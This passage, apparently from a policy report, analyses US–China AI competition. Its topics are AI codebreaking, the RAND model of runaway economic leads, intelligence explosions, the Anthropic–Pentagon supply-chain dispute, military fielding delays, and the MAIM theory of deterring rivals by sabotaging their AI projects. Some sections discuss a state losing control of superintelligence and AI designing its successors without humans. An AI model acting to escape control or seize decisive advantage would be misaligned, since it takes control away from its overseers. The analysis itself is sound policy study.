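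Cryptographers also have a replacement ready. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms. He said this would not hold if AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems cryptographers depend on.

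Leads may also be short. GPT-5.5 soon matched the first version of Mythos Preview on the small network. Kimi K3 completed the same attack in July, about three months after Mythos Preview, though less reliably. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests a third laboratory with similar models could find them too.

These arguments are strongest for flaws that everyone knows about. Nobody can patch a flaw that only an attacker has found. The criminals the NCSC observed mostly used cheap models and familiar techniques, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a government would do with a secret flaw. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also argues that defenders cannot yet let AI act as freely as attackers can. Many organisations will be slow to change their encryption, and the NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030.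 A three-month lead would give its holder time to copy large amounts of data or gain hidden access to many networks.

Averages smooth out some jumps. If hacking counts for a fifth of an index and a country's hacking score rises by 30 points, its overall score rises by only 6. The average may be the better guide to whose models will do more useful office work, but a government worried about its power stations or secret messages would care about the 30 points. Under a treaty that limited only the average, its rival could make that gain without breaking the rules.

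## Whether a lead over a rival grows or fades

A three-month lead in hacking matters much more if the leader can use it to extend the lead. Most technological leads fade because followers copy what works and skip the leader's mistakes. Some activities, however, have increasing returns, meaning each gain makes the next one easier. For example, a company with more users collects more data, which it uses to improve its product and attract more users. If AI works this way, one of two countries that start almost level could end up far ahead.

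A one-equation model shows what decides the matter. Let *g* be the gap between leader and follower, with zero meaning parity. Feedback, *f*, is the rate at which a lead enlarges itself, and catch-up, *c*, is the rate at which the follower closes it:

yearly change in the gap = (*f* − *c*) × *g*

Suppose, for illustration, that feedback widens the gap by 30 per cent a year and catch-up narrows it by 20 per cent. The gap then grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles in about seven years. If the figures are reversed, it halves in about the same time.

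In both cases, a gap of zero stays at zero unless something disturbs it. When catch-up is faster, any small gap that opens will close again. When feedback is faster, the gap will widen, so if a treaty tried to set two countries level, the balance would not last, because any small error in the count would keep doubling. In this model, whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on which effect is faster, not on the size of the lead.

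### The RAND model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, built a fuller version of this model. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. Two blocs, a leader and a follower, both have it, and the model tracks four gaps between them:

- technology, or how good each bloc's AI is
- deployment, or how widely its economy uses that AI
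- hardware, or how much computing equipment it has to run the AI on
- capital, or how much other productive equipment it has per person

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means parity, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Together they determine the gap in income per person:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

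The 0.3 is capital's usual share of national income. If the leader's AI is twice as good and everything else is equal, its income is about 62 per cent higher. Better AI also makes investment more profitable, so the leader adds capital until its income is double the follower's.

The gaps reinforce one another. Developers learn from systems in use, so wider deployment improves the technology, and better technology is worth deploying more widely. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows still more deployment. But knowledge also spreads, markets fill up and the follower builds its own data centres, all of which work to narrow the gaps.

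With plenty of hardware, two equations determine the direction. Let *T* be the technology gap and *D* the deployment gap:

yearly change in *T* = *l* × *D* − *c* × *T*

yearly change in *D* = *u* × *T* − *d* × *D*

Here *l* is how much developers learn from use, *u* is the extent to which better technology increases use, and *c* and *d* are the rates at which the follower catches up in technology and deployment. Both gaps close if *c* + *d* is positive and *c* × *d* is greater than *l* × *u*. Suppose both catch-up rates are 0.2, so their product is 0.04. If *l* and *u* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away. The gaps then grow by 0.3 − 0.2, or 10 per cent a year, as in the one-equation model.

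In this example the leader pulls further ahead even though its technology keeps spreading to the follower and its AI does not improve itself. Sytsma calls this loop between use and learning a "development flywheel".

### Four cases

Sytsma divides the model into four cases, according to how quickly capital responds to higher productivity and whether hardware limits deployment.

| | Plenty of hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
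|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Technology and deployment feed each other freely | The leader pulls away only if its extra income buys hardware fast enough |
| Slow investment | The direction is the same, but the income gap opens later | Delays in hardware and capital interact, and the gaps widen if they reinforce each other |

Hardware limits a lead when the leader's advantage in deployment would otherwise exceed its advantage in hardware. If the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, hardware would limit its lead only if it would otherwise use AI more than seven times as intensively as China. By this definition, hardware does not yet limit the American lead, even if American companies complain of shortages.

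Once hardware does limit deployment, the loop has to run through income. Let *m* be how strongly an income gap raises the hardware gap, and *h* the rate at which a hardware lead fades. With fast investment, the gaps close if *c* + *h* is greater than *m* and:

*c* × (*h* − *m*) > *l* × *m*

Sytsma varies *m* from 0.003 to 0.1, which he matches to spending 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP on AI infrastructure. The low end is close to what the world spent on cloud computing in 2025, and the high end would be a wartime mobilisation. If *c* and *h* are both 0.2 and *m* is 0.01, the follower catches up unless *l* exceeds 3.8, almost four times the highest value Sytsma considers. With the same *c* and *h* but an *m* of 0.1, the leader pulls away as soon as *l* exceeds 0.2. A hardware shortage can therefore hold the leader back in ordinary times but protect its lead once it spends heavily.

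In one of Sytsma's scenarios, the "stable gap", hardware can determine whether the technology gap grows or shrinks. With plenty of hardware, the scenario's feedbacks would double the gap about every five years. If hardware limits deployment, the same feedbacks let the gap shrink by half in about three decades.

Slow investment gives the follower more time. But when hardware is plentiful, the extra time cannot make a growing lead shrink, because the technology gap keeps widening while capital adjusts.

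### Four thousand simulated rivalries

Nobody has measured most of these feedbacks, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with feedback values drawn at random from a wide range.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap's own growth per year | −30% to +50% | How fast research becomes obsolete; estimates for automated AI research |
| Deployment gap's own growth per year | −36% to −9% | The spread of smartphones |
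| Hardware gap's own growth per year | −37% to −10% | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from use (*l*) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of better technology on use (*u*) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Output of an AI worker compared with a person | 1 to 16 times | Working hours, and a guess at efficiency |

In each simulation the leader has a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gains ground for reasons outside the model, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation. That advantage then fades, and the feedbacks determine how the gap changes. Sytsma says the leader has a decisive economic advantage if the feedbacks widen the gap so fast that the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful time. His benchmark for extreme cases is a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. If two blocs start level, the leader's income would have to grow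 about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that gap.

| Head start and investment | Gap closes (%) | Gap widens, but less than hundredfold (%) | Hundredfold gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 24 | 38 | 39 |
| 3 months, fast | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| 24 months, slow | 20 | 21 | 58 |
| 24 months, fast | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| All 4,000 simulations | 21 | 28 | 51 |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the gap closes. It mainly widens the gap further in the simulations where it would have grown anyway. Sytsma counts the middle group as decisive too, but after 20 years the leader's income in those simulations is only about 30 per cent higher on average, a smaller difference than exists between many neighbouring countries today.

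Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold income gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The model represents this as a technology gap with a growth rate above zero. Another 80 simulations reached it because leaders reinvested their income in hardware. Only two did so through the development flywheel alone, because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs into the hardware limit. The income gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold with an intelligence explosion, and longer by the other routes.

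The 51 per cent figure depends on the growth rates Sytsma chose to simulate, so it should not be read as a probability. Sytsma drew the technology gap's growth rate evenly from −30 to +50 per cent, so about five-eighths of the simulations had an intelligence explosion by assumption. About 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Readers who think an intelligence explosion is more or less likely than this can reweight the two rates to see what the model implies under their own beliefs.

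| Assumed chance of an intelligence explosion | Share of simulations reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 10% | 13% |
| None | 5% |

Sytsma checked that the results do not depend much on the hundredfold threshold or on small changes to his example scenarios. Those checks do not measure how likely an intelligence explosion is, which matters far more.

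The upper limit of 50 per cent also rests on some rough steps. Software improvements have recently had the same effect as doubling the available compute every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that only the leader automates AI research and that its software then improves four times as fast. He assumes that half of this progress affects the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation by the follower:

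0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

If only a tenth survived imitation, the result would be 0.21. The model also probably puts this number in the wrong place. A leader whose research runs four times as fast gains a fixed amount of ground each year, but the model multiplies the number by the existing gap, so a gap four times as large widens four times as fast. With a fixed gain of 0.53 a year, catch-up of 20 per cent a year and no other feedback, the gap in technology would level off at about fourteenfold, whereas a gap that widens in proportion to its size has no limit in the model.

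### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of workers never slows production. If people are needed for some tasks, extra AI adds less. When AI and people each contribute half of a country's effective labour, using 10 per cent more AI raises the total by only about 5 per cent. Sytsma finds that this need for people can change the timing of economic dominance and weaken the feedbacks that run through deployment, but does not rule out dominance.

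The model also assumes that AI does what its operators want, that feedback strengths never change, and that each bloc produces a single good. It has no alliances and no explicit trade between the blocs. Trade could narrow or widen the leader's advantage, since a follower that buys cheap AI services from the leader becomes richer but has less reason to develop its own. Sytsma presents the results as a study of which forces matter, not as a forecast.

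### Acting before the gap widens

Sytsma tested whether a follower could still change the outcome. He took the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap and restarted them from the point where the leader was five times as rich. He then tried two policies, denial and containment. Denial restricts the leader's chips and supply chains, which slows both its research and its deployment. Containment uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

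| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an explosion (%) | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

During an intelligence explosion, even strong denial usually fails and delays the hundredfold gap by little more than a year. If the follower acts well before the leader is five times as rich, strong denial works about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the explosions, but the results without one point the other way. Strong denial there succeeds three times as often as weak denial, and it works about equally well across a range of early starting points. (Only about 80 simulations fall into this group.)

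The follower would need something it could deny the leader. In the present rivalry, the United States leads and also restricts chip exports, while China's best equivalent is probably its control of rare-earth refining. In the model, a leader's restrictions have the opposite effect to a follower's because they slow catch-up. In the earlier example, cutting the follower's catch-up rate in technology from 0.2 to 0.1 halves *c* × *d*, so feedback half as strong is enough for the leader to pull away. A government that wants stable parity would therefore choose the opposite export policy to one that wants to preserve its lead.

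### From a lead to domination

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of how an AI lead could end a rivalry. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage, in his terms, when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This differs from an economic advantage. A country a hundred times richer than its rival might still be unable to coerce it, for instance because the rival has nuclear missiles on hidden submarines, and a country with a decisive weapon might not be much richer than its rival. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would lead to military or political control.

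Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the intelligence explosion, an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. If machines become better than people at designing machines, they can design still better ones, and each improvement shortens the wait for the next. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes six months and each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, then take about 27 months. But improvements may get harder to find. If each doubling takes 25 per cent longer than the last, there are fewer than four doublings in 27 months. The outcome depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

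The main reply is that a small lag never leads to disempowerment if the follower keeps pace. Suppose the follower reaches every level of ability six months after the leader. Turning AI into weapons or factories may take years, but if the follower does this as quickly as the leader, it will finish only six months later. The leader would therefore have only six months to disable the follower's nuclear forces and stop its AI programme.

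This is persuasive when progress is steady, but much less so when it accelerates, because the gap in ability then widens even if the lag in months does not. In the example where each doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the last, the leader has twice the follower's ability after six months. By the tenth doubling it has about 26 times as much, although the lag is still six months. A leader might do things with a 26-fold advantage that it could not do with a twofold one. It might also stop the follower from keeping pace, by cutting off its supply of chips or preventing distillation.

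Gradual progress would not make the follower safe either. Sytsma cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that decisive advantages can arise without a sudden jump, and Tom Davidson, who argued in 2025 that a country could come to dominate simply by outgrowing the rest. Both arguments require the leader to keep growing faster for a long time, and whether it can depends again on feedback and catch-up.

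### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated end to end. AI was automating some parts of the work, but Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that about 88 per cent of code changes at the company still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's own index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Argon's model card lists one danger level for automating AI research and another for accelerating it, and marks both as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance that Google DeepMind reports crossing one of them by the end of 2027 at roughly 31 per cent.

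Seven weeks after Argon's release, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

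These statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can be a major help with many steps of research without making the whole process much faster. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* adds that engineers working with AI agents finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Suppose coding takes 30 per cent of a research project's time and becomes six times faster. The project then takes 75 per cent as long as before:

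0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.75

Research is then a third faster, and even if coding took no time it would be only 43 per cent faster. Researchers spend the rest of their time choosing questions, waiting for experiments and judging the results. Kavukcuoglu's remarks may also reflect progress since October, though a company selling AI has reasons to overstate it. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, because the models were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth.

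One recent experiment tested AI on research more directly by giving agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers and having the papers' authors grade the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the questions from two papers submitted to a leading conference, and the authors rejected both attempts. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since, but an AI that can write most of a laboratory's code can evidently still fail at its research.

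The companies expect more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing their own code, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit entire files. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that laboratories and investors were increasingly planning around the possibility that AI was beginning to improve itself. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. People who spend this much presumably believe AI can improve itself, and they may know about unreleased systems, but their spending does not measure how fast research is going.

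Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that most data comes from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far AI has automated real research. They propose new metrics for the extent of automation and its effects, including whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether human oversight can keep up.

Even a large speed-up in AI research would not necessarily widen the gap between two countries, because AI would speed up the follower's research too. Suppose the leader's best model makes its research 30 per cent faster, and the follower's slightly older model makes its own 25 per cent faster. The leader then gains only about half a month on the follower in a year. The lead would grow quickly only if a small advantage in AI produced a large advantage in research speed. That could happen if AI research becomes fully automated above some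 level of ability and the leader gets there first. There is no sign so far of such growth in the lag of Chinese models, which was no longer in 2026 than its average over the previous three years.

The evidence up to December 2026 therefore favours the lower rows of the table on explosions, at least for now. It is a weaker guide to the next few years, because the change could come when AI takes over the last steps that still need people.

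A government would have trouble telling in time whether a lead had begun to grow or fade. CAISI put GPT-5.5 460 points ahead of DeepSeek's V4, and each score had a margin of error of 28 points. If that gap grew or shrank by 10 per cent in a year, it would change by 46 points. The margin of error on that change would be about 56 points if the errors were independent, so the change could be mistaken for noise. Sytsma recommends tracking the feedbacks directly by measuring how fast deployment grows, how much income goes into hardware and how much developers learn from use. Private companies hold much of that information, and a company whose research had begun to accelerate would have good reason to keep it from a rival.

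## AI a country has and AI its armed forces use

Comparisons of models and chips measure a country's latent AI power, meaning what its companies have built and the country could draw on. Its fielded power is the capability its institutions already use, and the two can differ greatly. On 27 February 2026, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. The success of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the British practice network that April was a poor measure of American military strength, because the Pentagon had just blacklisted the company.

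### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. It was the first frontier model on classified government networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention.

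The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down. In autumn 2025 they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

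The Pentagon had no interest in using AI for either purpose, its spokesman said, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who should decide. On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump announced his ban the next day, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

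On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's research and engineering, gave the official justification. He wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made him doubt the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

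Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers any supplier able to manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended, whatever the supplier's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

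On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former national security officials. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably grant the request. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month. For now, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run.

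### Whether the state can count on a company's model

Governments owned their nuclear warheads, but private companies pay for most AI development. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of American federal spending on non-defence AI research in 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. A company that pays for its own model can refuse a government contract, as Anthropic did. Clancy and Naugle's sovereign share measures how much of a country's AI is under domestic control. It would not have revealed this problem, because Anthropic's model, Claude, was entirely American.

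The refusal hurt the Pentagon less than it might have, because other companies accepted its terms. By the end of August the Pentagon had added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. A fair estimate of the AI available to American forces would therefore start from the best model whose maker will supply it. When several companies have similarly capable models, this may be almost as good as the best model in the country.

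A cautious rival might count Anthropic's models anyway. Lin found that the company's restrictions existed only in the contract, and that it could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military lacked permission, which a government fighting a major war could probably get much faster than it could build a chip factory. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing Mythos with Anthropic in August, in several sensitive contexts. But seizing a model would give the government only a fixed copy. The appeals court observed that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber", and keeping a model up to date requires the developer's staff.

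China's government probably has less trouble of this kind. Segal describes a decade of "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving civilian technology into the armed forces. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, although companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's. Beijing also has more suppliers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models, so losing any one would matter less. Many of those models are open-weight, so an army can download them without the developers' permission.

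### How Japan can be close to a bomb and still unarmed

Nuclear strategists have long had to decide how to treat countries that could build nuclear weapons but haven't, a condition they call nuclear latency. Japan has about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes a first bomb would need about 8 kilograms. On that basis Japan has enough for more than a thousand bombs, yet nobody counts it as a nuclear-armed state.

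The main reason is time. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported an internal government estimate that Japan would need at least three to five years to make a prototype warhead. IAEA inspectors, meanwhile, aim to detect any diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. What reassures Japan's neighbours is the difference:

warning = time needed to build the weapon − time others take to notice

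If building takes three years and noticing takes one month, the warning is 35 months. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on the same arithmetic. Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal's limits lengthened that to about a year. If inspectors needed a month to notice, other governments would have had about 11 months to respond instead of one or two.

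A similar agreement on AI could leave both countries with powerful models and restrict only their military use. It would work if putting a model to military use took a long time and rivals could see it happening.

### How long it takes to put a model to work

A connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in about 21 minutes, at one byte per parameter. The other steps in putting a model into military use take much longer, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude gives some idea of how much longer.

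The 180 days ended on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Switching frontier models took more than six months, even though the networks, users and surrounding software were already in place, though the Pentagon had moved its work on Maven, a military operations system from the contractor Palantir, months earlier. By most measurements made in 2026, America's whole lead over China is about six months. Starting from nothing takes longer, as Anthropic's top-secret clearance alone had required 18 months of vetting.

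Staff may not be able to do much with an available model, either because their systems limit it or because they haven't learned to use it well, and neither problem would be visible from a list of the models the Pentagon has licensed. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. The time difference is one person's estimate for office work, but a twelvefold difference is larger than most gaps between rival models. Another official refused to look at any work that staff had not put through AI at least once, because using it well was a skill they had to learn.

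A model that recognises vehicles in commercial photographs needs training on military images before it can be used in a weapon, and commanders need reasons to trust its answers before they act on them. It may also need chips that work inside a vehicle or missile. Chang (2021), in a doctoral thesis on AI and the balance of power, concluded that, for technical reasons, China probably could not make up a shortage of chips for autonomous weapons by taking them from its civilian economy. A country's total stock of compute can therefore overstate what it could use on a battlefield. If autonomous weapons proved decisive, Chang expected American and allied control of advanced chipmaking to favour the United States in fielding them for at least ten years.

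Armed forces also take time to put AI to use, but outsiders can see little of this delay. If an army takes six months to integrate a model and its rival finds out nine months after the work began, the model has already been in use for three months. An arrangement like the one that reassures Japan's neighbours would require inspectors inside military networks, which governments have never accepted for cyber weapons.

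### What the public record shows about China's military

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, want to gain an edge over the United States through "intelligentization", which means integrating AI and other new technologies throughout the force. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), published by the American think tank CNAS, describes the outcome as uncertain.

Most public evidence about what the PLA buys comes from its own procurement notices. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 66,000 records from 2020 for its report *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). It found 343 contracts for AI equipment, including autonomous vehicles and tools for analysing intelligence and predicting when machines will need repair. It estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In a 2025 report, CSET identified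 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The two searches differed in scope, so the increase is not a reliable measure of growth.

Chinese military researchers have also used open-weight models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT, using only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way of enforcing it. Anthropic also had no way of enforcing the restrictions in its contract with the Pentagon, but it knew who its customer was and could refuse to supply the next version.

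In October 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not establish whether all the systems it read about existed.

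An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related defence organisations. Reuters itself found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that named DeepSeek's models. The official may have had better access, and the inclusion of related organisations explains some of the difference. Neither count measures how many units use the models, and a tender shows only an intention to buy. Notices of secret purchases, which may cover the most important systems, are never made public.

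Chinese defence writers describe military AI less confidently than the sales material does. CSET reviewed 59 of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found worries about data, computer networks and the reliability of AI. These writers may have reason to exaggerate weaknesses to win funding, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap. The public record supports the claim that the PLA is buying AI for many purposes, and that some of its researchers build on open-weight models. It doesn't show how much of this AI works, or whether the PLA fields new models faster than the Pentagon.

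### Whether use matters more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic power depends less on who invents a technology than on who spreads it most widely. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve many industries. Their benefits take decades to arrive, and a country needs many ordinary engineers to adapt them to each industry. Ding thinks governments pay too much attention to leadership in a few new industries and too little to this spread, or diffusion.

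He bases the argument mainly on three periods. In the first industrial revolution, Britain's rivals had strong scientific institutions, but Britain had more people who could install and adapt machinery across many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but American companies spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries. The United States became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan made most of the world's memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American companies adopted computers more widely, helped by universities that trained more software engineers, and Japan never caught up.

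These cases support counting AI in use, but three are too few to rule out other causes. The United States also had a large domestic market and abundant natural resources, and Japan's growth suffered badly from a financial crash. The theory also describes slow change. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American factories made most of their productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. AI could spread much faster because it can run on existing computers and may do some of the integration work itself.

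A more serious objection is that some military uses of AI can matter without spreading. Chang simulated a nuclear war between the United States and China in which AI helped American forces track mobile missile launchers. This cut the area they would have to destroy to eliminate the launchers by a factor of 10 to 100, which was enough for a successful first strike when Chinese forces were at low to medium alert, although China could take countermeasures. One military command with one such system could change the nuclear balance even if few American factories or hospitals used AI. Breaking an important code would likewise require only one agency.

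*Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe's article on electricity and military change, answers that electricity's effects on warfare were also broad and slow, and depended on a country's industrial base. Both arguments can be right. Diffusion is probably a good guide to which country will be stronger in 2045, but a poor guide to what either could do in a crisis next year.

### Who leads in use

International measures of AI adoption rank different countries first. Microsoft estimated how many working-age people used generative AI in late 2025, partly from usage data from its own products. An IBM survey in 2022 asked companies whether they used AI. The International Federation of Robotics counts industrial robots, many of which follow fixed instructions and contain little AI.

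| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using generative AI, late 2025 | 28% | 16% |
| Companies using AI, 2022 | 25% | 58% |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2023 | 295 | 470 |

China's official internet agency reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. That is more than double Microsoft's estimate, and would put China ahead of the United States on the first measure as well. None of these figures covers armed forces. Gul describes China as more concerned than the United States with practical applications and with spreading AI through its economy. Ding, however, argued in a 2023 article that China was much better at innovating than at spreading new technology through its economy, so the usual rankings exaggerated its power.

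Ranking countries by how their governments use AI also produces a different leader than ranking them by their models. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) judges that China has a considerable advantage in using AI to strengthen the state, especially for surveillance, although American companies lead in frontier models. It gives no figures for that advantage.

The same reversal could happen between the two armed forces. If both field the same level of capability, the leader's advantage in use is:

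fielded lead = model lead − (leader's fielding delay − follower's fielding delay)

Suppose American companies reach a given level of AI capability six months before Chinese companies do. If the Pentagon takes 18 months to field it and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) takes nine, Chinese forces will have it in month 15, three months before American forces. If the PLA also takes 18 months, American forces will have it six months before Chinese forces, and if the PLA takes 24, the American lead grows to twelve months.

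Nobody outside China knows which of these estimated delays is most accurate. A treaty that counted models or chips would at least cover things outsiders can partly observe. But most of the military power that models and chips could provide would arrive too late to matter in a war lasting weeks, though it might decide the outcome of a war lasting years.

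## The proposal to deter by threatening sabotage

A country that is behind in AI might not need to catch up if it could stop its rival from pulling further ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), holds that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that because every state expects this, none will make the bid.

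*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses mainly on the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence might use it to invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger the state's rivals. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

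MAIM does not require the two sides to have equal AI. China could have weaker models and a seventh of America's compute and still be able to cut the power to an American data centre.

### A ladder of sabotage

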